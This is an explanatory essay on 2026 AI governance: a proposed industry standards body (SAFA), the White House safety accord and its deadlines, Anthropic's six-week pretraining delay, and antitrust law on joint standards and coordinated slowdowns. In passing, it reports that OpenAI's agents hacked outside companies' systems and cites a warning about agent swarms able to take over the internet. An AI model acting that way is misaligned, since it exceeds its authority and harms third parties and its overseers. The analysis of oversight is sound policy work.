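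The work on old promises could be the most useful of these in the short run. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had concluded in July that the developers' own safety frameworks "have weak teeth". For the promise to protect model weights, for example, SAFA might require a developer to limit how many employees can copy the weights, and to hire outsiders once a year to try to steal them. An auditor could then check whether the company had complied. These requirements are hypothetical, since SAFA has published none.

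The danger is that the companies that made the promises would also decide what those promises mean. If two of the three founders already limit access to their model weights, but none lets outsiders test its security by trying to steal them, a requirement to limit access is much more likely to be included in the final standard than a requirement to allow such tests.

Certifying auditors raises a similar difficulty. A common list of qualified auditors would make it harder for developers to shop for lenient ones, provided the list excluded them. But SAFA would draw up the list, and the audited companies would run SAFA.

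The working group discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job. The group had not formally approached everyone it discussed, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

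A former official of either party would help SAFA in Washington, where it might one day want legal powers. The candidates for scientific adviser would bring more technical authority but are closer to the companies. Beth Barnes founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which Amodei gave as an example of an embedded evaluator. She might have to advise on qualifications that METR would need to meet. Paul Christiano advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he might have to advise on standards that would apply to OpenAI.

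### Who would test, and whom

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already does some testing. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the growing number of tests that frontier models need, and they wanted to add tests beyond CAISI's.

SAFA and CAISI could divide the work of testing in several ways. SAFA could write the methods and leave CAISI to run the tests, which would keep the results in government hands but leave CAISI short of staff. SAFA could instead run its own tests, with the industry paying for the engineers and computing power that CAISI lacks. But then a model might pass one body's tests and fail the other's. Suppose CAISI found that a model could plan a cyberattack and SAFA, using fewer attempts, found that it could not. Unless the two had agreed in advance whose result counted,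 the developer could cite SAFA's result to justify releasing the model.

SAFA would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The group had not decided who could become a member.

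Leaving Meta out at first might be reasonable if its models were well behind. It would also spare SAFA an early fight with one of the executives who had opposed the federal version. But a developer outside the first round could catch up without paying for tests or waiting for results, a mild form of the free-rider problem. Leaving out open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because their release can't be reversed.

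The founders may disagree about open models. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed a July letter in favour of open weights. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, warning that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks and biological attacks but insisting that it had never called for a ban on open weights.

### A test nobody has to pass

SAFA's standards would be voluntary, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and the founders have not announced any penalty for breaking them. In the race described earlier, better tests and qualified auditors would raise *p*, the chance of detection, but without a penalty *F*, even certain detection would not remove the profit from skipping a test.

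The founders could create penalties by contract. Each member might deposit money that it would forfeit for releasing a model that had failed, or agree that SAFA could publish the failure. Nobody has reported such a plan, and it would bind only the companies that signed.

Customers could impose a penalty instead, if banks and hospitals refused to buy models that a SAFA-approved auditor had not examined. If customers did not care about SAFA, it would neither restrain OpenAI nor burden startups. But pressure from customers would reach companies outside SAFA as well as members, so it would also create the barrier that critics fear. 李 relayed concerns that SAFA could become a condition of entry that some rivals, especially open-model developers, would struggle to meet and have little say in writing.

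### What disappeared with federal oversight

SAFA keeps FINRA as its model but drops the government supervision on which FINRA depends.

| Feature | Hassabis's plan (July) | SAFA as reported (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Funding | Substantial and mostly from industry | No plan reported |
| Legal force | Voluntary at first, then a condition of entering the US market | Voluntary |
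| Testing | By the body, with federal agencies where national security is involved | Undecided |
| Companies covered | Any developer with a model above a benchmark threshold, open or closed | Undecided, with Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |
| Leadership | A board with an independent majority | Candidates for three posts; no board described |
| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | Not among the reported functions |

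The most important part of Hassabis's plan that SAFA lacks is the mandatory second stage. SAFA cannot bar a model from the US market, so a developer that has never joined can ignore its tests. Hassabis was vague about how and when testing would become mandatory, but he did state that goal.

The companies also lose some of the predictability they wanted after the government froze Anthropic's models in June. A federal body's approval might have discouraged another department from blocking the same model a week later. A SAFA certificate would lack that influence, and the Commerce Department could still block a model that had passed all of SAFA's tests.

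Some tests would be harder for a private body to run. For example, judging whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon may require classified knowledge, which SAFA could get through CAISI only if the government chose to share it.

Coordinating a slowdown may be the hardest function to recover, because it would require competitors to agree to hold back their products. Amodei expected to need government support for this. SAFA's reported functions are closer to product testing, which carries less legal risk but has less effect on the speed of the race.

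### The case for and against starting alone

Critics objected to self-regulation before SAFA had issued its rules. Stan reported that Bill Gates had called it insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised the idea at a conference in Amsterdam. On 22 September, two days before the report on SAFA, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

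Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection also applies to SAFA's auditors. They could accurately report that a company had skipped a test, and the company could still release the model.

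李 relayed a wearier objection from an unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum's history gives this some support, since three of its founders concluded within about three years that they needed another body.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, describes an alternative that critics of self-policing might prefer. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. They would have six months to publish the levels. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid a known risk would face legal consequences.

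Those six months would begin only after somebody had adopted the proposal, and the delay is the best argument for SAFA. Amodei estimated in September that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might arrive between March and September 2027. A private body that opened in early 2027 would barely be in time, and a law that Congress had not yet written would probably come later still.

Some of the people with the least reason to favour private rules accepted this argument. On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement by the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws. They called on the developers to agree on a common pacing framework immediately, and wrote that such coordinated efforts were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed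 the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse", but still proposed a way to structure safety talks until the government was ready to lead.

Starting early would also let a future regulator learn from SAFA's experience. SAFA could find out which tests developers learn to game and which incident reports are useless before a law required them. The head start is worth having if SAFA publishes its failures as well as its standards.

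The temporary arrangement could become a reason not to replace it. The White House had already told the companies to sort things out first. If officials wait to see whether SAFA works, and SAFA's founders wait for officials before adding penalties, each side can blame the other for the delay.

### SAFA in December

The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that deadline has not passed. They do not appear to have announced a chief executive, members or rules, and the last detailed news reports on the plan date from late September. On 29 September the White House announced its own accord with the developers, which may have changed what they wanted from a private body.

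Amodei asked for legislation by the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines his proposed law, which would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his call for mandatory testing by government agencies or by "third-party organizations they license". He also called for a power to block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

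Such a law would take over much of SAFA's work and let the government choose the testers. This makes it harder to see SAFA as Anthropic's way of keeping the government out, although a company can safely ask for a law it doesn't expect to pass.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The November essay also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

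Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. The company would lose no revenue immediately, since its current models would stay on sale, but it could lose sales later if customers chose a rival's newer model while waiting for Anthropic's.

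Outsiders can learn more from the delay than from OpenAI's pause in the summer. OpenAI's agents had just hacked two other companies, which would have given any company good reason to stop and investigate. Anthropic faced no such emergency, and it did not make its delay conditional on what its competitors did. The market-leading developer quoted by Lawfare, by contrast, expected to slow down if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

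A training run can start late because chips arrive late or research is unfinished, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready in November. Its embedded evaluators might be able to say, if they are allowed to publish what they find. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property, so a developer with no interest in public safety might have paid for some of the same work.

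The timing was convenient too. Ortutay noted that Anthropic had made its stock market debut on 19 November, after raising $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale. But Anthropic now has public shareholders who can sell if they dislike a delay, so the next delay may cost it more.

In the earlier Stag Hunt example, a sacrifice worth between 2 and 3 would work as a signal because it would be too large for an insincere company but still worthwhile for a sincere one. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether six weeks falls in the equivalent range. If its rivals slowed down for just as long, Anthropic would recover its lead and would have sacrificed little. But a company that cared only about winning would be taking a considerable risk that they wouldn't, which is the best reason to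 take the delay seriously.

It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave inside SAFA. Anthropic chose how long to delay, set the standard it wants to reach and will decide for itself when it has done so. A standards body with any power would have to make at least one of those decisions for Anthropic, possibly while its rivals were ahead.

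## The White House accord of September 2026

Two months before Amodei announced that delay, Anthropic and five other companies signed a joint promise at the White House that let each company set and judge its own safety standards. President Trump hosted AI executives for lunch on 29 September 2026 and posted the text on his social media site that night. Some reports call the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and others call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the new term instead of the old one.

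Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI, so later government statements list SpaceX instead.

### Four layers in under 400 words

The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits.

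If a model becomes much better at breaking into computer networks during training, the first layer, the company's own monitoring, should notice the change. This monitoring should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and alignment, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether somebody fixes the problems it finds. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator that independently assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them.

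Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board committee. But US law requires public companies to do this, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. For example, if a developer set an alarm to go off only when a model could break into nine out of ten test networks, a model that broke into eight would not trigger it, and the auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works. Hassabis's standards body would have tested the model itself. None of the accord's four layers makes a release wait for the auditor's approval.

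The board committee may be the most useful of the four. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much if executives are free to ignore its warnings, but a committee that hears from the team directly gives it someone else to tell. How much that helps depends on the directors' independence, which will vary. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a director who held up a Meta model might lose their seat.

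*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already took some of the accord's measures or had previously promised to. Anthropic, for example, had promised 17 days before the accord to admit embedded evaluators. The same commitments might require more change from xAI, which got an F overall in the Future of Life Institute's summer index.

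### The August framework

By early August the administration had drafted a different kind of check, the voluntary testing scheme that Trump had ordered in June. The Office of the National Cyber Director planned to show the draft to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The draft came after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Officials had not yet published how companies would submit models, how the government would test them or what would happen after a bad result.

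The August framework and the September accord are both voluntary, but they differ in who checks the models. Under the framework, government testers examine a model before its public release. Under the accord, the auditor works for the developer, which can choose a different one the next year. The accord covers more, however. The June order dealt only with hacking, whereas the accord also mentions biological and chemical threats and alignment. Its monitoring starts during training, so it would include unreleased models like OpenAI's prototype.

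The government could test finished models while auditors watch how companies build them. However, Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection after the lunch. He told reporters that it was "very hard" to have somebody come and get into these models because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### What "morally binding" means

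Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, the accord is a voluntary commitment that courts cannot enforce, and Duball noted that nobody had announced another way to enforce it. A company that breaks it would only be breaking its word to the president and the public.

He did promise some supervision. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he suggested about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. He also said that when people used frontier models for harm, the government would "nab them", and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That threat seems aimed more at criminals who misuse models than at developers who skip an audit. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that acts against companies for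 deceiving consumers. The commission would be a natural choice to bring a case against a developer that advertised an audit it never had.

A company that broke its promise could be punished in two other ways, one of which is the president's displeasure. The freeze of Anthropic's models in June showed every signatory what an annoyed administration can do. In the earlier game's terms, this *F* might be very large. But it would depend as much on how well a company got on with the White House as on what the company had done, so companies would learn to stay in favour.

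The other is a lawsuit. OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If a signatory's model caused similar damage next year, a plaintiff could cite the accord as evidence that the company knew what precautions were reasonable and had agreed to take them. No court has tested that argument. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, which suggests that it takes the risk of lawsuits seriously, although companies routinely list a wide range of risks in such documents.

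Participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start" and said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu read this as declaring the mission accomplished. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

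### Why Meta and Nvidia signed

Zuckerberg and Huang had reportedly helped to stall the draft order for a federal standards body. A few weeks later, both men signed the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Zuckerberg. He had sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before. He then talked to Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the lunch guests, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect and said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

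SAFA had three founders, and the accord includes those three plus Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The simplest explanation for the larger membership is that weak terms attract more members. Zuckerberg came close to saying so when he described the text as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". The accord contains no penalty and no common test, and the slowdown that threatened Nvidia's chip sales is not in any of its four layers.

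Wider membership can be worth some loss of strictness. Suppose each member of a strict pact reduces its risks by 5 units, and each member of a mild one by 1. Three companies in the strict pact achieve 15 units, and six in the mild one achieve 6. But the strict pact might collapse if its members lost customers to the three companies outside. If its chance of surviving is below 40%, the mild pact does more good on average, because 40% of 15 is 6. The case for the accord therefore depends on how fragile a stricter agreement would have been, and on whether the accord gets its signatories to do anything they weren't already doing.

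Microsoft and Amazon are a problem for this explanation. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch, yet neither company signed, although both had signed the longer White House list in 2023. It is unclear why. They may have needed more time to study a text that was only a few days old, but nine weeks later the White House was still dealing with the same six signatories. The accord was probably not too demanding for Microsoft, which had called for mandatory government testing. Microsoft may have thought the terms too weak to sign, but that is a guess.

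Europe's code of practice is another awkward case for the idea that weak terms widen membership, since it requires much more than the accord does and still attracted more signatories. Weak terms seem to help mainly when companies can avoid the rules by not joining, which they could not do in Europe.

Meta probably also preferred the accord because its own chief executive drafted it, whereas three competitors might have written the standards under SAFA. Meta and Nvidia both had reasons to want some agreement in place. Meta had disclosed a testing incident in August, and Trump used the same lunch to talk about winning over communities that oppose new data centres, which Meta builds and Nvidia supplies with chips. A short promise that satisfied the president would also make a tougher rule less likely. That motive fits what the two men did in September better than a change of mind about oversight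 does.

### Deadlines for December and January

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, so he knows how government oversight of an industry body works. His task force has no reported power over AI companies comparable to the commission's power over FINRA.

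The table lists the companies' commitments, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), beside some questions the published deadlines leave open.

| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, and when the work must end |
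| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | How detailed it must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee's review of compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The word "aim" in the last row comes from a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement commits the companies to the standards but says only that they "will aim" to have the committee meet.

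The order of the deadlines is a little strange. Companies must hire an auditor a month before the standards to be audited are due. The board committee should then review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so it might be judging controls that are only a few days old. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the directors could easily meet without an audit to read. At that first meeting, they could then check little more than whether the company has hired people and written documents.

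The accord's biggest gap is auditor independence. Under the accord, each company is to "partner with" an independent auditor, which the company hires itself. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and the December deadlines include nothing like the random assignment of auditors that Anthropic suggested in June.

The auditor's access matters almost as much. A company could meet the 31 December deadline with an auditor who only reads a summary of its monitoring system and interviews the system's manager, but that wouldn't raise *p*, the chance of detection, by much. An auditor who can search the system's logs and plant a fake attack to see whether anyone notices would raise it much more. The companies also haven't announced that they will publish the results. If they don't, a bad report goes to the board, and customers and rivals learn nothing from it. A sensible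 company would withhold some security details, but it could still publish whether the auditor found serious failures and whether the company had fixed them.

By 1 January, outsiders should at least be able to see which companies have named an auditor and announced a roadmap. That is more than they could check about most of the 2023 promises. Nobody has announced a penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

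### What a coming law would change

Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress could not agree on. Johnson, whose dinner conversation had led to the accord, told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The accord says that it may make sense over time to turn its steps into laws and regulations.

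The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills of late 2026 could serve as government backstops. Even before a bill passes, the prospect of a law can make a voluntary promise worth keeping. Suppose proper audits and controls cost a company 10 units now, but having them early would save it 15 units if a law later required them, by avoiding rushed work and a delayed product. Considering only its own costs, the company should start early if it thinks a law is more than two-thirds likely.

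The design of the law can change that figure a lot, partly through who does the testing. If the law accepted audits under the accord as proof of compliance, early work might save 30 units, and a one-in-three chance of a law would be enough to justify it. If the law instead required testing by government staff who ignored private audits, early work might save only 5 units and would not be worthwhile even if a law were certain.

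A power to block models also makes early work more valuable, because an unprepared company would lose sales as well as pay a fine. Anthropic's June proposal included such a power, at least in its strongest version, and OpenAI's did not. A short deadline has a similar effect, because a company with 30 days to comply after a law passes cannot wait for the vote before it starts preparing, as it could with two years.

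A less welcome effect is that a company that dislikes the law may keep its voluntary promises to prevent it. Say a law would cost each of the six signatories 50 units, and visible compliance by all six would cut the chance of a law from 60% to 30%. Each would save 15 units on average, which is more than the 10 it spent. But if each company's compliance contributed equally to that drop, it would save the company only 2.5 units. Each would therefore prefer to leave compliance to the other five, and the free-rider problem would return. Common deadlines help a little because they make it obvious who is late.

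A company with this motive would also concentrate on measures that legislators can see. It would hire a well-known auditor and announce an impressive roadmap by 31 December, but it would be slower to open its logs. It would have little reason to continue once the threat of a law had passed.

Companies' behavior reveals the least about their intentions when a law looks imminent, because sincere and insincere companies then have the same reason to comply. The signatories are under less of that pressure because the president opposes legislation and could veto it. If a company gives its auditor real access this winter and publishes the findings, it would be harder to suspect that company of doing so only because of Congress.

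## The antitrust lawsuit and the law on joint standards

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the development of AI. They want to prevent a joint slowdown and to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok across the United States. The White House accord, which came after the lawsuit, did not ask its signatories to slow down together.

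### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that was the day Amodei published his call for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July petition, whose signatories complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They argue that this harmed them because a subscription is worth less if rivals agree to improve their models more slowly than competition would force them to.

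The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or even an exemption from antitrust law. They object to a private deal that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through agreements with one another, so both sides say they are trying to prevent a disaster.

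The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. No ruling, settlement or formal answer from the companies appears to have been publicly reported since then, so the allegations remain untested.

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", without necessarily taking part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Both could be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss, and comparing tests is much safer than agreeing when to train the next model.

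### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts do not apply those words literally. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, as illegal *per se*, including deals between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm.

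The method a court uses to judge an agreement between competitors often determines who wins. Suppose two developers agree not to release new models before March. If the court condemns such agreements outright, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that this one harmed competition, and the developers cannot defend it by showing that the models needed more work. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs must show that the developers had enough market power to hurt competition, and the developers can defend the agreement by giving their reasons for it.

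Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could argue that a common test helps competition by letting customers compare models, but an argument that competition itself makes AI too dangerous would be much closer to the one the engineers lost. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thought a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who had never bought the product, but was not certain.

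Losing an antitrust suit is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, they would lose $240 million and could recover $720 million. Fear of such a suit can stop companies from cooperating even if they would probably win. In the earlier Stag Hunt, a company whose rival tests gains only 1 more by testing than by skipping. If coordinating their tests exposed each company to an expected legal cost of more than 1, skipping would again become the better choice whatever the rival did.

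### Why public statements don't prove an agreement

A company does not break Section 1 by slowing down alone, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, which courts describe as a meeting of minds.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territory. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court ruled that the case should not go ahead because each company had its own reasons for staying in its own territory, so their similar behaviour did not suggest an agreement.

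The AI executives' statements have the same weakness as evidence. The executives welcomed a proposal, which they could do without promising a rival anything. A stronger case would need private messages about how long to wait, or a delay that made no business sense unless competitors were delaying too. Three of the four defendants were holding private talks about a standards body that month, so the plaintiffs' lawyers would surely want to see the records, though talks about testing may not have covered slowing down.

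Public statements can still help to prove an agreement. If one company said "We will stop if you stop" and a rival replied "we accept", the exchange would be legally risky even in public. Vague support is safer because it binds nobody, but for the same reason a rival can learn little from it.

The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, but they sued only six days after the alleged agreement. Anthropic delayed training a model in November but presented the delay as its own decision, and the plaintiffs say they accept that kind of slowdown.

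### Two standards that competitors abused

Joint standards are much easier to defend than joint delays. About 600 private organisations write standards in the United States, according to *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026). The Supreme Court approved standard setting by competitors in a 1925 case about maple flooring, but became extremely suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s. Courts now apply the rule of reason to a joint standard unless it is a cover for a cartel.

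*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was a dispute over conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt as law, was deciding whether to approve plastic conduit. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal lost by four votes. The steel makers argued that they had only been lobbying, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because they had lobbied a private body whose voters included people with a financial interest in the result. The association later reversed its decision, and builders now use plastic conduit widely.

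*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from a misleading interpretation of a standard. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the society's committee on such devices. The competitor sent the society a carefully worded question, and the committee's chairman, who had discussed the plan with the competitor, wrote a reply implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it was a nonprofit and had gained nothing, because the committee members appeared to speak for it.

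SAFA could face both problems. The steel makers had to pack a meeting, but SAFA's three founders would start with all the votes unless they gave some to outsiders. Even if they wrote a fair test, an employee of one developer might give SAFA dishonest advice on whether a rival's unusual model had passed it. The rival could then sue SAFA as well as the developer.

### What the research and standards statutes protect

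The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and standards work some protection. Courts must judge covered work under the rule of reason. If the group notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who later sues it can recover only their actual loss, which would reduce the award in the earlier example from $720 million to $240 million.

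The Act covers joint ventures that do research, test products or exchange research findings. Two developers that contract with each other to design tests for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, as Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, and exchanges of price, cost or sales information that the joint work does not need.

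A 2004 amendment extended the Act to standards organisations, but only to those that are open, balance different interests, decide by consensus, and offer due process and appeals. The open committee that ANSI publicised in June fits that description much better than a body run by three developers. The amendment protects the organisation but not the companies taking part. Even if SAFA qualified, its founders could still face triple damages for what they did there.

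### Four things a standards body might do

The legal risk rises as a joint body moves from describing good practice to deciding what its members or their rivals can sell.

| Act | How a court would probably judge it | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Rule of reason | Sharing release dates or prices too |
| Agreeing on a minimum test | Rule of reason | Choosing a pass mark to suit the members |
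| Refusing to certify a rival | Rule of reason, with close attention to fairness | Applying stricter rules to the rival than to members |
| Agreeing to slow development | Possibly illegal without any weighing of effects | Limits that apply even to models nobody has found unsafe |

Sharing test methods is the safest form of cooperation under antitrust law. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Those models were already public. Testing unreleased ones would be riskier, because a tester could learn when a rival planned to launch a model and what it could do, then adjust its own prices or launch date. The companies could reduce this risk by having an outside laboratory run the tests and report only the safety results.

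Agreeing on a minimum test restricts members more. If SAFA's founders agreed to run the same biological-weapons test before every release, each would have to spend money but could still decide what to do with the results. If they also agreed to withhold any model that failed, they would limit what customers could buy. Hovenkamp thought members of a proper standards body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. Such a rule would be easier to defend if outside experts had set the pass mark and a developer could fix its model and try again, and harder if the founders had picked a mark that their own finished models passed and a competitor's did not.

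Refusing to certify a rival can be lawful, even when the rival loses sales as a result. Eliason, a refrigerator maker, sued and lost after the National Sanitation Foundation rejected its design. The court said a challenger must show either that the body discriminated against it or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

Suppose SAFA refuses to certify any model whose developer cannot switch it off remotely. No model with downloadable weights could pass. SAFA could reasonably argue that open models are hard to recall. The developer might answer that its model is too weak to need recalling, and that SAFA has certified equally weak models from its founders without asking how they would use the switch. If that were true, it would be good evidence of discrimination. Publishing its reasons and allowing appeals to people who don't work for competitors would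 help SAFA defend its decision and make a bad decision less likely.

Agreeing to slow development carries the most antitrust risk because it looks like a deal to restrict output. Felstead's 2025 paper applied antitrust law to a scheme proposed by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops working on it and on similar models. The other developers are told and stop similar work too, until safety precautions are in place.

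Felstead saw little antitrust risk if each company decided for itself whether to stop, and considerable risk if the companies signed a contract to stop together. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still oblige its competitors to stop, so a court might see the contracts as one agreement. The companies would not violate antitrust law by obeying a law that required the pause.

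For the contract to deter cheating, developers would have to write down the limits, let someone verify compliance and agree on a punishment. Felstead pointed out in an article on pausing that those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A looser arrangement would carry less legal risk, but members could abandon it more easily.

### Where Hovenkamp and Felstead differ

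Hovenkamp and Felstead agree that courts would be hostile to a bare agreement to slow down, and that a serious enough threat could change a judge's mind. They disagree about how much would be lost if the companies could not make such an agreement.

Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and he wants the law to allow it. He would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when models reach dangerous thresholds, but thinks this is unlikely soon. Until then, he wants officials to explain what cooperation they would accept. Hovenkamp does not trust competitors to choose the right pace because they would choose the most profitable one, which he expects would mean much less innovation than the public should want. He also thinks legislation is too political and too slow, so he puts more hope in standards bodies, with or without government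 members.

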